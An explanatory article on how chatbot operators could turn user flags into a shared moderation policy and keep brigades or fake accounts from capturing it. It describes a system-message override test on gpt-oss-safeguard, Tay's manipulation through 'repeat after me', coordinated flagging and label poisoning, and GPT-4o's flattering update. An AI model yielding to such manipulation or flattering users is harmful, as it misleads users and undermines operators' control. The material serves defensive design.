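# Building a chatbot's shared moderation policy from user feedback, and keeping a small group from capturing it

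## What it means to build a chatbot's rules from user flags

A guardrail is a component that checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot and can block or change it. Many guardrails rely on a guard model, a language model or classifier that judges whether a conversation breaks a policy. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, usually sets that policy, but users can contribute to it by filing flags, which are reports that an answer or a refusal to answer was wrong or harmful. The operator can pool these flags and use them to revise its shared policy, the moderation rules that apply to all users. Operators want flags because users run into failures that no tester thought of. However, a few hundred people, or one person with a few hundred accounts, could end up setting the rules for everyone else.

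Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a guardrail made of several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each a version of the company's Claude model that detects one kind of violation. When a classifier detects, say, an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that sets out how the model should behave), and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this kind of layer "active" moderation and call retraining the model itself "passive" moderation. They infer from the code of Microsoft's Copilot interface that Microsoft added such a layer in May 2024 to stop the chatbot from answering questions about elections.

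The policy that a guard model applies can be a page of ordinary prose. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this approach "policy-as-prompt". The operator writes the rules in plain language and gives them to a language model along with the material to judge, so changing the rules means editing a document. The paper concludes that writing prompts is not, on its own, an appropriate way to secure meaningful community governance. Since anyone can edit the text, a community also needs a way to decide whose edits to accept.

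### The path of one flag

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can give a child of a certain weight. The chatbot refuses and tells her to see a doctor. She presses the thumbs-down button, picks a reason and adds a comment that the dose is on the side of the box. The operator receives her flag with the conversation attached.

One such report is weak evidence, so software groups it with similar reports, in this case a cluster of refusals about common medicines. An employee or a language model reads the cluster and drafts a rule that the chatbot may state the dose on the packaging of a non-prescription medicine, unless the user has mentioned self-harm. Reviewers test the draft on past conversations, then adopt, amend or reject it. If they adopt it, the operator releases it. The next day, a man in another country who has never flagged anything asks about ibuprofen and gets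 the dose instead of a refusal.

No chatbot operator appears to have published a complete system of this kind. The sequence described here is a composite, and several of its steps exist separately. For example, Anthropic groups conversations by topic to study how people use Claude, and OpenAI has turned people's ratings of answers into proposed rules.

If a user sets a personal filter that stops a chatbot from discussing medicines with her, and regrets it, the mistake affects only her. A flag that feeds a shared policy can change answers for other people, like the man with the ibuprofen question, who did not file it, do not know it exists and might have objected. For that reason, an operator may keep some fixed rules that user feedback cannot change, such as a rule against helping someone plan a poisoning.

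Operators have a practical reason to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes how the company maintains its public document on intended model behaviour, says that real use contains a "long tail" of situations that appear only at scale and that no training process can cover. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would add more test cases, especially ones "uncovered through real-world use".

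There is also a mathematical reason to expect guardrails to keep making mistakes. A guardrail can over-block, stopping acceptable conversations, or under-block, letting harmful ones through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard running on a computer can avoid both kinds of error entirely if and only if some algorithm can tell, for any given output, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on one particular word meets that condition. For a policy that does not, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many acceptable outputs. The proof gives no error rate, and real guardrails may still perform well. But for some policies no design can remove the trade-off, so somebody has to keep choosing which errors to tolerate, and a group that captures the policy gets to make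 that choice.

### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They set a high standard of proof because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, since the benefit could come from a mistake, coincidence or bureaucratic drift, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions explain a good part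 of the move.

A chatbot operator would struggle with the first of these demands because there is no agreed measure of the public interest in whether a chatbot should quote paracetamol doses. A narrower definition is easier to apply, in which a group captures a shared policy when it controls the policy and has more influence over it than the policy's stated decision rule assigns to it.

The decision rule is the procedure that turns flags and judgments into a change. It might count every user once, or it might use a trust weight, a number that sets how much a user's judgment counts, usually based on their record. It might use bridging, which scores a proposal by its support among people who usually disagree instead of by its total support. Or it might give the question to a random panel, a group of users drawn by lot. Each procedure implies how much influence each person should have, and the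 operator can compare that with the influence a group actually had.

The drawback of this definition is that if an operator never states its decision rule, there is nothing to measure capture against, and a complaint of capture becomes a complaint about the outcome. The advantage is that the test does not depend on intent, which Carpenter and Moss require and which flags rarely reveal. Intent still matters afterwards, when the operator must choose between banning some accounts and merely counting them differently.

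A majority that gets its way has not captured the policy. If the rule counts users equally and 600,000 out of a million want the chatbot to withhold doses, the other 400,000 have lost a vote. The result may still be unjust. James Madison, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, thought that a majority could form a "faction" hostile to the rights of other citizens. The remedy is fixed rules or a different decision rule, because finding fake accounts does not help against a real majority.

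It is also not capture when an operator deliberately gives an affected minority a larger say. For example, the operator might give people with epilepsy more weight on questions about anti-seizure drugs. If it states this rule beforehand, their extra influence is what the rule assigns. Problems arise if other people pose as patients to get the same weight, or if patients' extra weight also affects rules on unrelated subjects.

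Honest error is harder to distinguish from capture because it worsens the policy in much the same way. The difference is that no group has more than its share of influence. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI relied too heavily on short-term feedback when it updated GPT‑4o, and the chatbot became flattering without any attacker being involved.

The best-documented case of capture in an online community is the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian editions and people who work across the wider project. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, the edition's article on Jasenovac, a Second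 World War concentration and extermination camp, described it as a "collection and labor camp". Since 2016 the edition has averaged 181 active editors a month and has been read on about 4 million devices a month, so very few of the people who used it were in a position to resist.

The Serbian edition, which was similar in size and age and faced similar threats, largely escaped such a takeover. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the difference to three conditions that coincided in the Croatian edition: it looked like a valuable target, its administration was not very open in its early years, and its members preferred personal, informal arrangements to formal ones. The comparison rests on interviews about two communities, and Wikipedia administrators have powers that a chatbot user with a thumbs-down button lacks. The case is still relevant to chatbots because Wikipedia had written principles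 on neutrality and sourcing throughout. Critics could use those principles to identify the takeover, but it went on for about a decade despite them.

The Croatian administrators shut out acceptable contributions and let unacceptable ones in. Capture of a chatbot's policy can likewise cause over-blocking or under-blocking, and an operator that watches for only one will miss the other. A group that wants a subject silenced could flag every answer that contains a dose until the chatbot refuses the mother with the paracetamol question. Users can also flag refusals, so a group that wants dangerous doses on demand could report each refusal as a fault until the operator relaxes the rule.

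Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. If a small group has skewed one rule about painkillers, the shared policy may still be worth keeping while the operator fixes that rule.

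### An example with numbers

Later calculations use a single invented case. Its assumptions are these:

- A chatbot has 1,000,000 users. They disagree about whether it should state doses of common non-prescription painkillers or send people to a pharmacist.
- In one week, 150 people each file one flag on the topic. They act in good faith and independently, after real conversations, and they report refusals: they want the chatbot to give doses.
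- In the same week, a group of 200 accounts files five flags per account. These flags report answers that gave a dose, and the group wants the chatbot to stop giving them.
- The 200 accounts belong to the total of 1,000,000. They may be a brigade, meaning real users who coordinate their flags or ratings, or Sybil accounts, meaning accounts that one person or organisation runs and passes off as separate users. At the outset the operator does not know which.
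- Nobody else flags the topic that week.

The example is about how much influence the larger group's flags should have, not who is right about doses. The larger group might even have the better medical argument.

### From Tay to the thumbs-down button

Public attempts to steer a chatbot predate the current generation of language models. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* (2016). Microsoft had been fairly careful by the standards of the day. In a post that the AI Incident Database preserves, the company described filtering, stress tests and studies with diverse groups of users, and said it chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by interacting with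 many people.

Within a day Tay was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline, according to the BBC's *Tay* report. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not explain how the attack worked. Many believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then absorbed the phrases into its vocabulary, though PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* presents this only as a common belief. Tay is a loose precedent because it had no flags or shared policy of the kind discussed here. It did show how quickly a few people could spoil a chatbot for everyone else when its maker had planned for many kinds of abuse but not for theirs.

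Later chatbots collected feedback more formally. In 2022, Meta invited the public to rate BlenderBot 3's replies, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have since become standard. Operators can use such ratings for preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. A user's flag can therefore change the answers other people get without anyone writing a rule.

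### What operators disclose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all collect user reports and say something about what they do with them. In the statements below, none of the three companies explains how many flags it takes to change a shared rule or how much each user's flags count.

OpenAI's help page on reporting content describes the most direct link between a user's report and a shared filter. The company's Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may apply filters that help keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources in future. These filters cover only sources, a small part of moderation, and OpenAI doesn't commit to reviewing reports or applying filters. Reporting a conversation also gives OpenAI access to it for training. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that feedback allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even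 if the user has opted out of training.

Specially trained teams at Google review feedback on the Gemini chatbot. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* adds that the data helps the company "detect and avoid unsafe requests or responses in the future", and that Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers a product built around users' notebooks, mentions improving "the product for everyone". Neither page explains how Google gets from reviewing feedback to making improvements.

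When a user rates a conversation, Anthropic stores it for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The same page says that conversations "flagged for safety review" may help the company improve its detection of violations, but does not describe flagging as something users do. In an archive of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. It also gives an email address for safety reports, but does not explain how those reports affect the updates. Removing identities, as Google and Anthropic both do, protects the people who report, but makes it harder to discover that one person sent two hundred reports, unless the operator checks before removing the identities.

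OpenAI has said more about its Model Spec than any of the three has about filters. Public feedback is one of several inputs, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. Because staff make the final decision, a group of users who submit many flags could capture the document only by swaying those employees.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is the closest thing to a published example of the whole process. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and a separate automated procedure drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the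 rest aside. User flags would follow a similar path, except that OpenAI chose both the participants and the prompts. This makes it hard for an organized group to insert itself, but it also prevents users from raising problems the company hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI also didn't check with the participants that the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

Stanusch and colleagues complained in 2025 that outsiders could not examine the moderation decisions of chatbot companies. European law may now make some of those decisions visible. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that it is the first chatbot in that category, with 159 million monthly users in the EU against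 a threshold of 45 million. Services of this size must identify, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to elections and civic debate. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026 as the compliance deadline, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's risk assessments will describe what happens to a user's flag.

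## Deciding which rules to share and where feedback takes effect

Before an operator collects flags, it has to decide which questions they may be used to settle. A user who dislikes swearing only needs a personal setting. Whether a chatbot may help someone make a nerve agent should not be put to a vote. Most disputes fall between these cases, and an operator can sort them by dividing its rules into four layers. Fixed rules are at the top, followed by the shared policy, then community rules for a group that uses the chatbot together, such as a school, a hospital or a patients' forum, and finally personal settings for one user.

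A lower layer can always be stricter than the layers above it, but it can be looser only where they allow it. A school could stop the chatbot from writing pupils' essays, for example, but could not remove the rule against helping someone poison a person.

### Placing a matter in a layer

The operator can start by asking whether an answer could harm people outside the conversation. If it could, the user's consent is not sufficient, and the rule belongs in the shared policy or among the fixed rules. If the worst an answer can do is offend the person who asked for it, a personal setting is enough.

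The severity of possible harm helps the operator decide which rules to fix and which to leave to the shared policy. Any process driven by feedback will sometimes go wrong, so the operator should share only those questions where it could tolerate the worst mistake until someone corrects it. It could tolerate a week of over-cautious answers about ibuprofen, but a week of giving out working instructions for growing a pathogen could do damage that no later correction undoes. Severe harm can also justify a fixed rule when the user is the only person at risk, as with methods of suicide.

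Reasonable disagreement is a reason to decide a matter at a lower level than the shared policy. If informed people accept the same facts but still want different answers, and nobody else is in danger, the operator has little reason to impose one answer on all of them.

The paracetamol question shows how the tests combine. The mother is asking on behalf of a child, so a third party is at risk, and an overdose can be serious. However, the correct dose is on the box, so stating it adds little danger, and sensible people disagree about whether a chatbot should do so. The question therefore belongs in the shared policy, subject to a fixed rule on poisoning. A user who wants no medical answers can turn them off with a personal setting. A hospital might have a community rule that lets its staff see doses the packaging omits, if the shared policy permits this and the hospital can verify who its staff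 are.

Flags should not determine which layer a matter belongs to. A group that cannot win a change to the shared policy might try to have the question moved to a community, where it needs fewer supporters. It could also make a settled question look contested just by flagging it heavily.

The software must enforce the order of the layers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models, to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so that a hosting company and a developer can each control guardrails at their own level. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to trick the model into saying it. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b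 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the rates may differ when they classify content. Even so, an operator should not rely on the order of text in a prompt to protect its fixed rules. A separate classifier that no user or community can edit would be safer.

### One policy or many

A single policy treats users equally and is easier to inspect, since a journalist or regulator has only one text to read. It is also harder for a small group to capture. The 200 accounts in the painkiller example are 0.02% of a million users but would be 10% of a community of 2,000. The group that took over the Croatian Wikipedia might have struggled in a larger community.

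The argument for having many policies is that a single one can't suit every use. The French AI company Mistral built its guard model Shieldstral partly for this reason. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, its developers say that material suitable for a cybersecurity tool could be harmful on a mental health platform. Separate policies also limit the damage from capture, because a group that takes over a community of 2,000 controls only the answers those 2,000 people get. If most contested questions are settled in community policies or personal settings, the shared policy also becomes a less valuable target.

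These arguments support a short shared policy that covers risks to third parties and little else. If communities add their own rules, the system must find the right ones for each conversation. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model that first picks a policy from an editable tree, with branches such as privacy, cybersecurity and legal compliance, and then judges the case under that policy. On 7,033 test cases, it picked the right policy 93.1% of the time, and the full process took 240 milliseconds on average. Its developers designed it for AI agents, which take actions as well as talk. A chatbot with the same accuracy would consult the wrong rules in about 7 out of 100 conversations, and users might well report these mistakes as bad rules.

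### Four places where feedback can act

Suppose the operator has decided that the shared policy should cover painkiller doses, and that the chatbot should give the dose printed on the packaging. The operator can apply that decision in four places.

Feedback takes effect most directly through the written policy that a guard model reads. If an employee adds a clause about doses listed on packaging, the guard model applies it when the next user asks about ibuprofen. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the company's internal version of this system lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

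The operator could instead store past cases, so that nobody has to state a general rule. Reviewers decide that the refusal to the mother was wrong, and save the conversation with that decision. Software converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the ibuprofen question arrives, the software converts that too and finds the stored cases with the most similar numbers. It then adds those cases to the guard model's prompt as examples to follow.

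*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit with a similar lookup. A developer writes sample messages and the steps that should follow them, and the system retrieves the samples closest to each new message. In tests on banking questions, the toolkit needed at least three samples of each type of request to perform well. This is only partial evidence for a case store, because the samples came from a prepared dataset and showed the system what a customer wanted, not whether an earlier answer was a mistake.

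A third option is to retrain a classifier. Reviewers label thousands of conversations as acceptable or not, including the ones about painkillers, and engineers train a model to reproduce the labels. A traditional classifier learns the policy only from the labelled examples, so changing a rule means relabelling the affected examples, retraining the model and testing the result. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

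Finally, the operator can use preference tuning to change the chatbot itself. It gathers ratings of answers that give doses and answers that refuse, typically trains a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The chatbot should then give doses without the need for a guardrail. But as Rebedea and colleagues point out, rules trained into a model are hard to change while it is running, and each one needs a large set of human ratings. The adjustment can also affect answers on subjects well beyond medicines. The GPT-4o update, for example, made that chatbot flattering.

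The table compares the four. The times are rough estimates, and they leave out the time people spend debating the change.

| Where feedback acts | Speed | Legibility | Ease of reversal | Side effects | What one user's input can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Hours to days | High: anyone with access can read the rule, though not predict every verdict | Easy: restore the old text | A new clause may conflict with old ones | Nothing until someone adopts a rule, then possibly everyone's answers |
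| Store of past cases | Minutes to hours after review | Medium: people can read each case but must guess the principle | Easy: delete the case | The case may influence conversations that only look similar | A lot, if few similar cases exist |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Low: people can inspect the labels but not the rule the model learned | Moderate: restore the old model, which also removes other updates | Verdicts may shift on nearby topics | Little, unless the topic has few labels |
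| Preference tuning | Weeks or more | Very low: the change is spread through the model | Hard: restoring the old model discards everything else it learned | Tone and behaviour may change on any topic | Usually very little, but the effect is hard to trace |

The last column covers one person acting alone. If the operator used the painkiller flags directly as training labels, the group of 200 accounts would supply 1,000 of the 1,150 labels on that topic, or 87%. In a case store that retrieves three examples at a time, two planted cases could outweigh a genuine one. Separate experiments have examined how much of the training data a group must control to steer a model.

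The written policy is the best starting point for a contested rule because it is the only place where an outsider can compare the rule users supported with the rule the operator adopted. Anyone claiming that a small group captured the policy needs that comparison. A case store can then help with borderline examples. A classifier suits a stable rule that the system must apply quickly, and preference tuning suits broad habits that the operator has already tested in some other form.

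One of these components can cancel a change made in another. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model checks against the written rules. If someone adds a rule about a subject that the classifiers miss, the reasoning model never applies it. Relaxing a rule can also fail if the refusal came from the chatbot's own training. That may be true of the refusal that annoyed the mother, in which case she would still get no dose even if the operator deleted every guardrail rule about medicines. So the operator needs to record which component produced each refusal before it acts on flags about refusals.

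### Guard models that read a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It takes a policy and some content, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The reasoning helps a reviewer see why the model blocked something, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented material that does not reflect the policy. The method also uses a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total.

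Nvidia's alternative, which Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, is much smaller, at 4 billion parameters. It checks text and images in 12 languages and accepts custom policies written in ordinary prose. It can give a verdict alone or explain its reasoning first. On two tests of custom policies, it averaged an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.83 for the best competitor. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Turning on the reasoning did not consistently raise scores, so Singh and colleagues present it mainly as an aid to auditing. Without reasoning, the model averaged 33 milliseconds to check text against a custom policy.

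Several newer guard models produce no explanation. Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, answers one yes-or-no question at a time, and software turns the probability of each answer into a score. A long policy can therefore require many runs per post. To apply the policy of the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each type of harm. Musubi's PolicyLM avoids this by scoring several categories in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, say it is fast enough for live chat, where a model that writes out its answer can take seconds per check. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) makes a similar claim for the company's own model and calls it the most "policy-steerable" of its size. Both announcements come from organisations with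 a stake in the models, so an operator should test the models on its own rules.

### How well guard models follow a policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this ability. It contains 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation has three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The model has to list every rule that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven.

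At L0, the easiest level, each rule stands alone, such as "The chatbot must not state a dose above the one on the packaging." Some rules are on the right topic but don't apply, to catch models that only match keywords. L1 adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The draft rule about painkillers belongs at this level because it allows the packaging dose unless the user has mentioned self-harm. L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy using a fictional framework with its own vocabulary, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. Policies average 16 rules at L0, 29 at L1 and 33 at L2.

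The table gives the percentage of conversations in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

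The scores in the first three rows are low partly because the measure is strict. A model that finds five of six violations scores nothing for that conversation, even though a guardrail would have been right to block it. A more forgiving measure takes all the rules that either the model or the answer key marked as broken, and calculates the share on which the two disagree. For GPT-5.5 reading whole policies, that share was 10% at L0, 15% at L1 and 31% at L2. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and settled the answer key's labels by majority vote. Experts who checked a sample agreed with those labels just over 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test trained people on the task.

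The strict measure is somewhat relevant, though, to an operator that revises its policy in response to flags. If the guard model blocks the right conversation but labels it with the wrong rule, the operator may amend a rule that was working.

The gap between the two rows for gpt-oss-safeguard is the most useful result for someone building such a system. At L1 its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged for it. So the model could apply many of the rules but could not work out how they fitted together. This also helps explain why the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did so well on Mistral's test of unfamiliar rules, with an F1 score of 94.1% according to The Decoder, since in Shieldstral's format a model answers one question at a time. Splitting up a policy takes more work, because an average L1 policy would need 29 separate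 checks and someone has to record which exceptions belong to which rules.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a common mistake at L0 was reacting to a word without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its trigger. A guard with the same weakness might apply the painkiller rule's exception and block the dose because a mother mentioned a news story about self-harm.

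A more basic worry is that a guard model's verdicts may depend little on the policy's wording. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a policy, deleting only the rules they broke so that the conversations became acceptable, and checking how often a guard changed its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, built specifically to apply custom rules, did so only 36% of the time and otherwise kept enforcing the deleted rules.

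The guard model introduced in the same work appears to have a related problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) finds that it usually identifies the right clause, but that its verdict barely depends on the clause's content. Users of a chatbot with such a guard could get the shared policy changed, see the change published and still receive the same answers as before. A simple test for this problem is to delete a rule and check whether the guard's verdicts change.

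Training can reduce the problem. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on pairs of examples in which an AI agent's actions stayed the same but the policy changed, and with it the correct verdict. Their 4-billion-parameter model judged 89% of cases correctly on their own test, against 64% for DynaGuard-8B. On the test that accompanied DynaGuard, DynaGuard-8B did better, with 80% against 72%. Each guard did better on its own makers' test, so neither result is strong evidence of how a guard would handle a third party's rules. The test cases in *AdaGuard* also record agents using software tools, not ordinary chat.

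### Recognising what a community values

Another difficulty is that much of what a community wants never appears in its written rules. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise these unwritten preferences. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including ones for history, personal finance and video games. Half the comments scored in the top 5% for their community and half in the bottom 70%, and each model had to tell the two groups apart.

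The main measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models that received only instructions did poorly. GPT-4o scored 0.58 when given the comment and a short description of the task and community, and 0.62, the best prompted result, when it also saw the comment being replied to. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently help. ModernBERT, a small model trained separately on each community's comments, averaged 0.74.

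With basic prompts, the language models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. Goyal and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it tended to favour longer, more effortful comments and penalise swearing, and that it missed in-jokes. A chatbot operator that asked a similar model to enforce "the spirit of the community" might end up enforcing general standards of politeness instead of the community's own.

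Adding three labelled comments from the same community to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.58 to 0.60 and did not help two smaller models. This is discouraging for a case store, although the researchers did not choose examples similar to the comment being judged, as a case store would.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that platforms should move towards a separate model for each community, but their results support training on community data more clearly than they support separate models. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost the same as the separate models' average of 0.74. The data also dates from 2016 and 2017, the newest prompted model was GPT-5-mini, and votes reflect timing and popularity as well as values. Recognising a comment that people like is also a different task from recognising an answer that breaks a rule.

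Training is also limited by how much data a community can supply. Each of the 15 communities supplied about 4,000 comments for training. At the rate of good-faith flagging in the painkiller example, a community of 2,000 people would produce about one flag on the topic every three weeks. Most small communities would therefore have to write their rules down and keep them simple enough for a guard model to follow.

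## Collecting flags and reading what they show

Once an operator has decided which rules feedback may change, users need a way to report mistakes. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay and inspected 40 popular products with AI features. Eight had no feedback mechanism. Many of the others used lightly modified forms for reporting bugs or rating general satisfaction, which did not cover problems such as biased or offensive answers.

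### What each kind of report reveals

When the mother with the paracetamol question clicks thumbs-down, the operator learns that something displeased her, but not whether she objects to the refusal itself or to its tone. It can also be unclear what a user is rating. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether they were rating the item the AI had just produced or the whole feature.

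Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons work worst for reporting serious problems. When the researchers described a potentially harmful answer, some participants ignored the thumbs because they thought these were only for voting. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Adding a flag icon beside the thumbs confused some people, who could not see how it differed from a thumbs-down. The plain label "Give feedback" worked better, and was enough to show many participants that the thumbs led to a form.

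A list of reasons takes a few seconds more and lets software sort the reports, but users mostly report what the operator thought to list. Frik and colleagues found that the lists always covered matters like relevance and accuracy but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options a level down or in a separate menu. An operator with such a list could easily conclude that its users rarely see harmful answers. Participants found eight options manageable, though several wanted an "Other" at the end, and most did not realise that they could choose more than one.

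Free text takes the user the most effort and can reveal the most. It is the only place where the mother can explain that the dose is on the side of the box, the fact the draft rule depends on. But many people find it hard to describe what went wrong. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, several participants said they struggled to put the problem into words. They were talking about correcting a chatbot during a conversation, but people probably have the same difficulty with a blank box on a form.

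These forms work best together. Several of the eBay users thought a company was more likely to act on a report that had both a reason to help sort it and a comment to add detail. A reasonable design starts with the thumbs, then offers a short list of reasons and an optional comment box.

### Reporting a wrong refusal

The list should include an option such as "The chatbot should have answered this." It takes one more click, but it lets users report over-blocking, which a form for harmful content misses. The user never saw the blocked answer, so she can only judge that her request was reasonable. A reviewer has to rerun the request without the guardrail, in a private test, to find out what it blocked.

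Few companies invite such reports. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024 for *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. Only five explained how to report bad output, apart from copyright complaints. Five explained how to appeal a moderation decision, but most of those appeals were about account restrictions. Only three mentioned feedback from users who thought the tool had wrongly blocked something.

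The same researchers analysed 130 Reddit posts and their 3,839 comments about using six of the tools for creative work. Users of five tools complained about blocks on harmless requests. One user could not ask an image generator for a "headshot", apparently because the word also has a violent meaning. Users of all six said the filters ignored context, for example by treating violence in a medieval story as a real threat. The complaints came from people who chose to post, so they do not show how common the errors were, and the companies may have changed their filters since.

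One of these users received so many unexplained warnings that they stopped trying new requests and then stopped using the tool. An operator will get no more flags from that person, so complaints about refusals may fall only because the people who had them have left.

An operator that collects only reports of harmful answers will also get a lopsided record, because every flag will favor a stricter rule and none will show when the rule has become too strict. Collecting only reports of refusals creates the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues recommend clear procedures for both reporting harmful output and appealing blocks.

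### Who flags and who does not

Most people never press the feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who regularly used a coding chatbot. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations.

Users of other specialised tools give feedback at similar rates. Users of the Asta research assistant rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of an AI tool that comments on scientific papers voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), people learning English rated about 3% of the grammar comments they viewed. None of these tools is a general-purpose chatbot, and the ratings include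 praise, so the share of ordinary conversations that users report as harmful or wrongly refused is probably lower.

People give feedback much more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of a genetics assistant in which 11 participants had to send feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 reports for 111 conversations. The operators of a public chatbot could not expect that much cooperation, but they could ask a random sample of users for a rating instead of waiting for volunteers.

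Among volunteers, a few heavy users can supply most of the feedback, even without an organised campaign. The English learners left 588 ratings. Of the 259 students who rated anything, 188 did so only once, so the other 71 supplied 400 ratings, or 68%. The ten most active students gave a median of 18.5 ratings each.

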